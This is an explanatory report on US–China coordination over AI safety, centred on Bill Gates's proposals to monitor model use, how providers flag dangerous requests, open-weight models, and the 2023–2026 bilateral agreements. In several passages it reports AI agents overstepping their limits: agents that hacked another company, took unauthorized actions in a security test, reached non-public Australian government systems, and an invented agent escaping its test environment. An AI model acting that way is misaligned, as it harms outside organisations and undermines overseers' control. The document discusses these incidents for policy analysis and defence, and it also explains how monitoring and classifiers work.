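# US–China coordination on AI safety, and whether Chinese developers would monitor their models as American ones do

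## What Gates proposed and how the use of an AI model is monitored

US–China coordination on AI safety is the attempt to get the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI systems, to guard against the same dangers through a treaty, an informal understanding or each country's own rules. One danger is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Another is that AI systems act outside their makers' control. Developers' measures against misuse are called safeguards. One safeguard is monitoring, which means recording what people ask a model and what it does for them, identifying dangerous use, and acting on it or reporting it. American politicians spent much of 2026 arguing over whether the United States can require safeguards of its own companies without giving China an advantage.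 The answer depends partly on whether China would require them too.

Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft and chairs the Gates Foundation, discussed AI safeguards on NBC's American interview program *Meet the Press*, in a conversation recorded on 24 September 2026 and aired on 27 September. According to International Business Times Australia's *Bill Gates Warns Rogue Actors With AI Could Drive a Billion Deaths*, Gates said that federal law is needed and that "we do need to monitor any sophisticated model and record exactly what's being done." He said that all countries should want safeguards, and that he "totally" disagreed with anyone who says China won't put them in place. He explained briefly that he expects China doesn't want bioterrorism or big attacks by non-governmental groups.

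Gates's remark was aimed at the argument by President Trump and other opponents of regulation that new restrictions would simply give China the upper hand, as summarized in the Reuters report *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*, carried by KSL. Gates answered that the rules would add "a little administrative burden" without slowing American companies much. In his account, the United States would impose its requirement without waiting for a Chinese promise, and China would have its own reasons to do something similar.

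Gates had been more tentative a month earlier. In a Reuters interview that appeared in AsiaOne's *Bill Gates, alarmed by AI, has policy ideas he wants to discuss* (2026), he thought China might agree to restrict potentially dangerous model releases if the US took the initiative, and he hoped to meet Xi Jinping later in the year. On NBC he was sure that China would want safeguards, but much less sure that countries could agree on them. Rai (2026), in *AI could cause a billion deaths, safety concerns 'not a hoax'*, reports that he compared an international agreement on safeguards with the Cold War negotiations over nuclear weapons and expected it to be difficult, because private companies have driven AI and are moving fast.

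### The terms of the proposal

Gates wants records of how models are used, as well as refusals, because in biology a legitimate request can look like a dangerous one. He told NBC that he wished it were easier to tell a person who wants to design a drug from a person who wants to design a weapon, and that models need monitoring because the two are so close. RadarOnline's *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Cause 'A Billion Deaths'* (2026) reports both remarks. RadarOnline is a celebrity tabloid, but The Daily Beast's *Bill Gates Shares Chilling AI Prediction* has the same words about intent. A pharmacologist and a poisoner may well type the same question about how a molecule acts on the body. Only the rest of the record might distinguish them: what else they asked, who they are, and whether they work in a laboratory.

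For the same reason, he thinks a kill switch, an emergency means of shutting a model off, would not be enough. *A billion deaths* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes him as saying that moderating bad behavior takes "insight and records of what's being done", which an off switch doesn't supply. In September he still thought the switch would work ("we can turn off the computer"), but by early December he doubted that too. According to *Μπιλ Γκέιτς* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα, he told a conference in San Francisco that the off switch was an illusion, since shutting the systems down could cut the power to hospitals or disable a country's cyberdefenses.

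Gates was most specific in August, when he published a long essay on AI. He told GeekWire, a technology news site, that monitoring should be mandatory for any model that can design new molecules, which would let someone engineer a new disease. He said the rule should cover free models as well as commercial ones, and that lawmakers should write it so that a company can't copy the model elsewhere and remove the monitoring. He called this common sense and complained that nobody had made a specific proposal for it.

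The August test doesn't match the danger well. It might miss a general chatbot that coaches someone through growing a known pathogen, because the chatbot designs no new molecule, but it would cover a specialized program that suggests proteins to a drug company. Gates's September phrase, "any sophisticated model", would presumably cover both, but it is too vague for a regulator to apply. Two days after the NBC broadcast, he broadened his proposal again in an interview with the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein. *The most dangerous thing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called for a supervisory layer of safeguards and monitoring in all AI models.

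Olson (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a mid-October Axios article, that Gates was preparing a much larger campaign on AI safety but had not yet defined its exact form, so it would be a mistake to treat his proposals as a draft bill.

### Hosted and open-weight models

His clause about stripping matters because developers release models in two ways. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, so the provider can see and log each user's requests and the model's answers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds), so anyone with suitable hardware can alter the model and run it on their own machines.

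The difference matters because monitoring depends on a provider between the user and the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine has no such provider and can remove the developer's safeguards.

A free chatbot account usually gives access to a hosted model, not an open-weight one. Gates, who mostly uses the term "open source", has worried about open models for some time. In a January letter quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that a non-government group using open source AI tools to design a bioterrorism weapon was an even greater risk than a natural pandemic. He conceded to Klein that anyone can take an open-source model and switch off its monitoring. According to Constantin, he proposes letting open models stay free and customizable but requiring them to run on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still there. That would in effect turn an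 open-weight model back into a hosted one, and it works only if people can't run a copy somewhere else.

### How a provider handles a suspicious request

Providers already catch people this way. Israel National News' *Bill Gates warns AI could trigger events leading to 1 billion deaths* mentions a case from September, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said it had disrupted attempts at dangerous use, including one by a user who wanted help planning experiments with avian influenza. The following is a simplified, invented example of a similar request reaching a hosted model. Providers differ in the details, and not all of them take every step.

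1. The provider identifies the account. The user signed up with an email address, and perhaps a phone number or a payment card, so the provider can connect this request with earlier ones. The provider sees these details, and the payment company sees some of them. If the user came through another firm's app, the model's provider may see only that firm's access key, and the firm alone knows who the user is.

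2. The provider's servers log the request, the answer, the time and the account. The log sits with the provider, and normally only a few employees have permission to open it. How long the provider keeps it depends on the law and on the contract. Some business customers negotiate for little or no storage, which leaves less to examine later.

3. A classifier reads the exchange. A classifier is a smaller program that flags requests or answers that look dangerous, and it usually gives each one a score. No human being has seen anything yet. Above a certain score the system can refuse to answer, or pass the question to a weaker model.

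4. A reviewer reads the flagged exchange. This is the first person to see it, either an employee or a contractor, and he or she may also look at the account's other conversations. For a question about influenza the reviewer needs enough biology to tell a vaccine researcher from someone with no evident reason to ask.

5. The provider suspends the account. The user now knows that something has happened. Other providers don't, unless the companies exchange warnings, and so the user can try a competitor or open a new account under another name.

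6. The provider reports the case to an authority, such as the police. This is the first point at which a government sees anything, and it sees the records that the provider chose to send. To get more, investigators would normally need a legal order.

Most of the difficulty lies between the third step and the fourth. In a hypothetical example, a provider handles ten million requests a day, a hundred of them dangerous, and its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct. Specialists cannot read 100,000 conversations a day. The provider can raise the score at which the classifier flags a request, but it will then miss more of the dangerous ones. It can use a second, slower classifier to check the requests flagged by the first. Or it can refuse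 flagged requests automatically and accept that it will turn away people with good reasons to ask.

Gates told Klein that Anthropic had set the filters on Mythos and Fable, two of its most capable models, too high, so that users who ask about cancer end up with one of its smaller models. This is a little at odds with his remark about a small administrative burden, since part of the burden of strict monitoring falls on the medical researchers he wants AI to help.

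Gates seems to want a larger role for the government than it has in the example, where it gets involved last and sees the least. Osmonbekov reports him as saying that the government should require developers to build in monitoring and safeguards, including records that allow authorities to see how models are being used. He also told NBC that law enforcement and politicians should join the discussion about what monitoring looks like. This could mean that developers must keep logs, which the police may demand when they have grounds for suspicion, or that authorities have constant access to everyone's conversations. These would be very different laws, and a country might readily accept one and refuse the other.

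### Monitoring AI agents, and testing models before release

The six steps all concern a human user with bad intentions. Developers also monitor their own AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The log may look similar, but the developer is checking whether the agent has stepped outside its assigned task, and there may be no outside customer. Suspending an account doesn't help, so the developer has to stop the agent, cut its access to other computers, or halt the training run.

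Gates distinguishes between misuse of AI and loss of control over it. In NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), he asked whether AIs would come under the control of bad people or slip out of human control, and he has since called misuse the more imminent risk. Loss of control is also a real risk. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said in July that an autonomous agent had gone rogue during a security test and hacked into another company. By the end of September, Osmonbekov writes, OpenAI had paused training for the second time in less than three months while it looked for ways to prevent such behavior. Anthropic had temporarily halted the training of some unreleased models after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both companies also have staff who look for suspicious biology requests, but doing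 that well is weak evidence that a company can keep its models under control. This applies equally to any Chinese company that can show it has a well-run system for monitoring its users.

Before a model is released, testers try to find out what a capable, malicious person could do with it. The provider can then use monitoring to see what people actually do with it after release. Testing matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer may have no later chance to see how people use it.

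The United States has a voluntary scheme of this kind. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June, the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. The order bars turning the program into a licensing requirement. Gates told GeekWire that the whole thing "seems so empty to me" and that he couldn't see what threshold the testers were examining or what would happen when a model crossed it.

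Gates does not consistently distinguish between testing AI models and monitoring their use. In *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), a *New York Times* interview in The Philadelphia Inquirer, he defends "mandatory reviews" of any AI system that someone could turn into a weapon by making new molecules, which sounds more like testing than logging. He talked to Reuters about restricting releases, and he told NBC that China would put "safeguards" in place, a term that could cover testing, monitoring and release restrictions. If China tested every model before release but logged nothing afterward, his prediction would arguably be correct, but China would fall well short of the monitoring he asks for in the US.

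### Three meanings of "comparable" monitoring

The question of whether Chinese developers would monitor their users comparably to American ones has three parts, and the answers could differ.

Would Chinese developers, like American ones, monitor for people who try to use a model for a biological or cyber attack? Gates's one-sentence reason is relevant because it concerns what the Chinese government does not want to happen. But a government can also order thorough monitoring for another purpose, such as catching fraud or forbidden speech. The provider would then have the accounts, logs and reviewers, but its classifier would not be trained to recognize a dangerous question about influenza.

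Anyone can largely check whether Chinese developers would use the same monitoring methods as American ones by comparing the laws and the companies' published policies step by step. A different method isn't necessarily weaker. For example, the first step, identifying the user, is easier where every account carries a verified legal name than where an email address is enough. Similar written policies are also weak evidence of similar monitoring, because two providers can both run a classifier but set it so differently that one flags one request in a hundred and the other one in a million.

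Chinese and American developers would get the same results from monitoring if a person determined to make a pathogen failed as often with a Chinese model as with an American one. Of the three questions, this one matters most to potential victims and is the hardest to answer. Outside testers can send suspicious requests to hosted models in both countries and count the refusals, but they can't easily see whether anyone later read the log or called the police. Their count would also leave out every copy of an open-weight model running on a private machine, whichever country the model came from.

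## What Washington and Beijing have agreed since 2023

Neither government has publicly promised the other that its developers will monitor how people use their AI models. Since 2023 the two have agreed to hold talks about AI, keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and set up a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In November 2026 American officials described two further understandings with China, on military decisions and on "joint guardrails", but the official Chinese account of the meeting includes neither.

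None of these agreements is a treaty, which would put both countries' duties into one text and normally need approval from two-thirds of the US Senate. After most of these meetings, each government published its own summary. The two summaries are often close, but each government chooses what to include and how to word it. It's fair to assume that both sides agreed to a promise that appears in both summaries. If it appears in only one, the claim may still be true, but the other government can easily deny it or say that it meant something else.

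### Talks under Biden

Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union issued at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause serious harm, particularly in biotechnology and cybersecurity. They encouraged, but did not require, developers to be open about how they plan to monitor and limit dangerous capabilities. No later US–China text comes closer to the monitoring that Gates wants.

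The same month, the US and China recognized the need for formal talks of their own, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the outcomes as modest.

A White House national security official and a State Department technology envoy led the American delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China sent the foreign ministry department that handles North America. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, lists the country's science ministry, economic planners, internet regulator and industry ministry in supporting roles. Geopolitechs argues that Beijing treated the talks as another way to steady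 the whole relationship, as it had once used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risks.

In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official, in Beijing. The Chinese press release afterward indicated that there would be a second round of AI dialogue; Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI* has a translation. The round didn't take place before Biden left office, and neither the Geneva channel nor the envoy's position at the State Department survived the change of administration. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

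The one substantive result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the dialogue resumed in 2026, Asia Society called this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

The promise is narrow, covering the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the software that might warn a president of incoming missiles. Outsiders also cannot inspect either country's nuclear command system to check compliance. But each government could keep the promise on its own, since it runs its own nuclear forces. A promise to monitor AI models would be harder to keep, because each government would have to make its private companies carry it out.

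### The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

On 19 May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing that month, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in answer to a question that the two leaders had had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. Xinhua's official report, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no date or agenda for the dialogue. South China Morning Post (2026) linked the decision to both countries' growing concern that people would misuse increasingly powerful systems, which is also Gates's main worry.

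It took four months to arrange the first session. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two sides would meet shortly before Xi's visit to the US. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for talks on AI, trade and investment. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for national security incidents, and that he wanted a shared vision of "common goals and common threats". The agenda for the AI discussion did not include American export controls, which limit the chips China can buy.

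China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). So finance and trade officials were now in charge, whereas diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks. The finance and trade officials already meet often (New York was their eighth round), so they don't have to build a new channel. But a dispute over tariffs or minerals could interrupt the AI talks too, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

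Trump and Xi then met in Washington for three days, and the official results included AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the key passages of the two governments' statements side by side. Both governments promised a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. These passages cover communication between governments and include no obligations for developers.

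The wording differs a little. In the White House version, the two countries had already "established" their dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by" November. In the Chinese version, they had agreed to establish it and would hold the exchange "in" November. I wouldn't read much into the preposition, but the verb matters slightly more, because a government can agree to establish something and then delay doing it.

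The two governments also use different names for the forum. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text has "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all artificial intelligence, but researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, so a reader could easily take the American text to be about machines that don't exist yet. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Trump later said that Xi liked it too. But China's English texts still used "AI" in November, so only the American side seems to have adopted the term.

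ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the two sides also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. That might be as useful as the AI channel if one country mistook a runaway program for a military attack. The same report found no major breakthroughs at the summit and said the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

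### Whether the incident channel works

The incident channel is the most practical commitment the two governments have made, and both have put it in writing. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said its purpose is to let each side promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models.

A week later, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear.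 That sounds weaker than September's agreement to establish one, though the wording may only reflect the reporter's caution. Neither government has announced that the channel is open.

The case for a US–China channel for AI incidents is strong. In June 2026, during an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. He compared the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during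 the Cold War.

Consider an invented case, in which an American company's agent escapes its test environment and breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. Before anyone in Washington can send a warning:

1. The developer has to notice what its agent has done, which it can do only if it monitors the agent.
2. The developer has to tell the US government, and quickly, although the news may be embarrassing and expensive.
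3. An American official has to decide that the incident is serious enough to report to China, and has to know whom to contact.
4. A Chinese official has to receive the warning, believe it, and pass it on to the people who are deciding how to respond.

The September agreement covers only contact between the two governments and leaves the first two steps to each country's laws and to the companies. If developers don't monitor their agents, their government may have nothing to report until the other side complains. The fourth step is awkward too, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to blame a runaway agent. Chinese officials would want evidence, perhaps the developer's logs, which an American company would be reluctant to give them.

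The channel's usefulness against misuse will also depend on how an incident is defined. In written comments to the news agency AFP, carried by The Straits Times, the investment fund founder Stephen Wu asked whether the definition would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A user's request for a chatbot's help with avian influenza would probably not count as a "national security incident" if the provider just blocked the account. But that user might then try a Chinese provider, which would benefit from a warning. A channel for these cases would need a much lower threshold and a way to share information about individuals, and neither government has proposed such a channel.

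### Exchanging methods for testing models

In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for checking advanced models before developers release them and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes, so for now such sharing is an American expectation.

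An exchange of this sort could be worth having even if it went no further. For example, American specialists could explain to their Chinese counterparts how they check whether a model still refuses a dangerous question when a user rephrases it, without sharing the questions themselves. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects cooperation to begin with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details, though he warned that distrust could get in the way. He considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

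But the exchange would not require a Chinese or American developer to run any particular test, publish the results, or hold back a model that failed. It also covers testing, not the post-release monitoring that Gates wants.

Ahead of the Shenzhen talks, Scott Bessent cautioned that US and Chinese interests will not always coincide and that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026).

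Both governments had planned the next exchange for November, but by 17 November they had not announced a date. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Chinese account of that meeting does not mention a separate session between officials or the incident channel.

### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi spoke for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. This was Xi's proposal, and Xinhua does not report a reply from Trump. It also reports a joint decision to draw up an "action plan" for relations in general, which could eventually include AI.

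The two leaders also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the three issued a joint declaration. In the full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI or repeat the Lima promise about human control of nuclear weapons, though it would have been a natural place to renew that promise and get Russia to join it.

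Trump gave rather different impressions of his position on AI rules on consecutive days. At the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that "we have to watch it". Euronews headlined its report *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Back in Washington on 20 November, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, called this a new move for a president who had been adamant that regulation would help China win.

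The two positions are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies but is content to make a private arrangement with Xi. He seems to see AI as a matter for two countries. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he portrays the US and China as the only leading players and says that "Whoever wins SI wins". His remark about guardrails is some evidence that he has become more open to rules, but he gave no details of their content, their timing or how the two countries would apply them. They might include monitoring, but they might equally be about weapons or amount to another round of talks. Someone in Washington would also have to turn a guardrail into a law, an order or a contract before it could bind OpenAI or Anthropic.

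Bessent was more specific. On the day of Trump's press conference, he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He counted this among the trip's major achievements. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. VOA is the US government's international broadcaster, so it had no obvious motive to play the result down.

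Xi's call for AI to remain under human control fits what Bessent described, but it is much more general. China could stand by it and still deny that it had agreed to anything about its armed forces.

Bessent's description is also loose. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. It is also unclear what counts as involvement, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends. He added that China's military wants AI precisely so that it can make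 decisions faster than its adversaries.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. For AI, the first signs would be a named office in each government for the incident channel and a published definition of an incident.

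### The commitments compared

Either government could abandon any of the commitments below without breaking a treaty. "None announced" means the governments have published no way for either to check on the other.

| Subject | Text or spoken claim | Binding? | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks in general | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023, with other countries | No | None announced |
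| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Joint affirmation by Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | None announced |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Written statements by both governments, September 2026 | No | The public can see whether the governments announce meetings |
| Incident channel | Written statements by both governments, September 2026 | No | None announced; no public definition of an incident |
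| Exchange of methods for testing models | Speech by Bessent, 10 November 2026; American side only | No | None announced |
| Human control of AI in general | Remark by Xi in the Chinese account, 19 November 2026 | No | None announced |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Spoken claim by Bessent, 20 November 2026; American side only | No | None announced |
| "Joint guardrails" | Spoken claim by Trump, 20 November 2026; American side only | No | None announced; content undefined |
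| Monitoring of users by developers | No bilateral commitment | – | – |

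## The case that both countries will want monitoring

Most of Gates's reasons for expecting China to want safeguards would apply to any government. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Terrorists and criminals could use AI to do great harm in either country, and neither government wants that.
2. Monitoring makes such attacks harder, because a provider can notice an attacker and cut off access.
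3. Monitoring costs little compared with the harm it prevents.
4. Each government therefore has its own reason to require monitoring, whatever the other does.
5. An agreement would therefore only have to coordinate rules that both governments already want.

If this is right, monitoring is easier to agree on than arms control. A country that stops a bioterrorist attack benefits even if its rival fails to stop the next one, whereas a country that scraps its missiles is worse off if its rival secretly keeps some. The argument applies only to people both governments want to stop, so it isn't a reason to expect limits on military AI.

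### Why the threat is common to both

In an interview with *The Economist* published in early December, Gates said the main biological risk comes from a group of fanatics. According to *Даже Билл Гейтс бьет тревогу* (2026), a translation by the Russian site InoSMI, he ranks attacks by powers of ten, so level three means a thousand deaths and level six a million. He considers levels five to seven intolerable and says some respiratory pathogens could kill on that scale. A disease of that kind would probably reach both China and the US wherever the attackers released it, so each country would have a reason to care about monitoring in the other as well as at home.

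Gates is less sure how likely such an attack is. Nobody has an obvious way to profit from one, and he accepts that the world may be lucky and no group will try. His interviewer reminded him that he had once put the risk of a bioterrorist attack at 50 times that of a natural pandemic. That figure seems hard to test because there have been so few attempts.

Cyberattacks are much more common than biological attacks, because criminals can demand a ransom and collect it anonymously in cryptocurrency. Gates thinks attackers will keep their present advantage for another five or six years, until AI has rewritten the world's vulnerable software. Until then, they can attack banks, hospitals, and water and power systems, which both countries need. He hopes not too many states will want to carry out such attacks, but a government that employs hackers has a more complicated interest in stopping hacking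 than in stopping a plague. The two governments' interests therefore seem closest in biology, where the risk is hardest to estimate.

### How monitoring would hinder an attack

Gates told *The Economist* that technical mistakes in past terrorist attacks, including the one on the Tokyo subway, held deaths to about a hundredth of what a group with a state's abilities could have caused. The Tokyo attackers used nerve gas, so their case is only an analogy for biological attacks. A capable model might help attackers correct such mistakes, but a provider that monitors its users has a chance to withhold that help.

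The interviewer objected that getting a model's help with a pathogen is still far from carrying out a successful attack. That is a good reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts, but it also strengthens the case for monitoring. Someone who needs advice on growing, storing and spreading a pathogen has to ask many questions, perhaps over months, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice the plan.

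Attackers can avoid monitoring if they have another model to use. Gates says an attacker today would choose an open model over one from Anthropic or OpenAI. In *一财专访比尔·盖茨谈AI* (钱, 2026), an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he also says that China and the US each have at least four institutions at the frontier, and that all eight leading models now outperform the best model of about four months ago. If the models are also this close in biology, an attacker whom the strictest provider turns away can switch to the least strict one and lose only a few months of progress in model capability.

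Each country's monitoring is more valuable if the other monitors too. This is a good reason to want an agreement, but it weakens the claim that each government would act regardless of what the other does.

### Chinese scholars who see the same dangers

Xiao Qian raises almost the same worry about biology as Gates in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. She fears that small groups or even individuals might gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, and writes that neither China nor the United States benefits from such a future. She writes that biological misuse and cyberattacks deserve particular attention, drawing both risks from the International AI Safety Report, which more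 than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao lists AI's potential to help terrorist organizations among the dangers that no country can deal with alone. He wants the two countries to think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

Xiao repeated the point in *Beyond the AI race* (China Daily, August 2026), calling for talks on safety standards, crisis communication and risk evaluation. *China Daily* is a state newspaper. It printed the usual note that her views aren't necessarily its own, but the article shows at least that a scholar can argue publicly in China for cooperation with the US on AI safety. It doesn't show that the government has decided to require anything. Xiao and Sun want joint discussion of how to test models and classify risks, and better communication after incidents, but they don't ask for users to be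 monitored. Their essays support the claim that both countries face the same threat, but contain little about the burdens of a remedy.

Xiao also reports that many experts she has met on both sides share similar concerns. She met them in unofficial "Track 2" dialogues, where scholars, former officials and company staff talk without power to bind their governments. The Tsinghua center and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of such talks on AI and security since October 2019, including while the two governments had no AI dialogue of their own. People who attend these meetings have chosen to spend their time on cooperation, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the officials who don't attend.

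The participants have also published three reports on AI terminology. The September incident channel still has no public definition of an incident, and using a definition that specialists from both countries have already debated would save the negotiators some time. Sun expects unofficial talks to build a consensus that can eventually support official ones. For example, he proposes that scholars and retired officers discuss which weapons besides nuclear ones humans should always control before the governments take up the question.

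The state-run tabloid Global Times also welcomed the essay Gates published in August. It quoted his sentence that "some cooperation between the US and China will be required" and agreed that no country can manage these risks alone. It used the essay to criticize American politicians who call Chinese AI a security risk, but did not discuss Gates's demand for monitoring.

### How much monitoring can cost before the argument fails

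The argument depends most on the premise that monitoring is a small burden. Gates told Reuters in August, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that he wanted countries to monitor whether AI can create molecules and carry out biological attacks. Reuters paraphrased him as saying that this would not get in the way of any tech industry's development.

The claim that both countries will want monitoring is most plausible for this narrow proposal, because relatively few people design molecules and the providers of hosted models already keep logs and run classifiers. A legal requirement would keep careful companies from losing customers to less careful ones in the same country. If both countries had the rule, it would also protect them from foreign competitors, so each country would lose less business by requiring monitoring.

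A made-up example shows why the cost of monitoring matters so much. Suppose monitoring in both countries prevents 10 points of harm to each. Monitoring in only one country prevents 4 points of harm to each, because many attackers switch to the other country's models. Monitoring also has a cost for the country that does it, which is 1, 5 or 8 points in the table. The middle columns show one country's benefit minus its own cost.

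| Cost of monitoring | Both countries monitor | Only this country monitors | Only the other monitors | Neither monitors | This government's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 0 | Monitor, whatever the other does |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | 4 | 0 | Monitor only if the other does |
| 8 | 2 | −4 | 4 | 0 | Don't monitor, whatever the other does |

When monitoring takes 1 point off a government's score, the argument holds. Each government monitors out of self-interest, and an agreement only has to settle the details. At 5 points, each government is willing to monitor but doesn't want to be the only one, so the outcome depends largely on whether one of them goes first or they can start together. At 8 points, both would still be better off if both monitored than if neither did (2 points against 0), but each would do even better by leaving the monitoring to the other. An agreement would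 then need inspections, penalties or some other way to prevent cheating.

Besides computers and staff, the cost in this example has to include the harm done when a filter wrongly turns away cancer researchers, the loss of customers to less strict providers, and whatever an open-weight developer loses if it can no longer let people download its models.

Monitoring could require a large sacrifice from China if it meant restricting open-weight models. Gates told *The Economist* that he would propose to Beijing a global standard under which nobody could move a model into a completely unsupervised environment, and he expected little resistance. That standard seems to conflict with open-weight releases, which anyone can download and run without supervision. In the August article in China Daily, Xiao cites an open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as a sign of China's rapid progress, and she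 says China favors "open innovation" that spreads the benefits of AI more widely. She could share all of Gates's fears about bioterrorism and still object to restricting open-weight models.

Gates's own criticism of the technology industry raises a further difficulty, because it is unclear why companies would need a law to make them monitor their models if monitoring is so cheap. At a *Financial Times* summit on 4 November, he said that companies can't regulate themselves and that once several of them are involved, only governments can solve the problem, according to a summary by ITHome, a Chinese technology site.

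A government has more reason than a company to pay for monitoring. A company that skips monitoring saves the whole cost, while other people suffer nearly all the harm from an attack. A government has to deal with every death in its own country. But part of the harm would fall abroad, and governments may neglect that part much as companies neglect harm to the public. The case for monitoring therefore depends on the danger at home being large enough by itself to outweigh the cost.

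In the August essay Gates urged the countries that host the leading AI developers to begin meeting now, before competitive pressure makes cooperation harder. In the table's terms, he seems to expect the cost to rise as competition increases. He also proposed a new international organization that would borrow from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. Aviation rules mostly coordinate airlines that all gain when pilots and controllers follow the same procedures, whereas nuclear inspections exist because a government might cheat. Since Gates wants to borrow from both, he presumably doesn't expect self-interest to be enough in every case.

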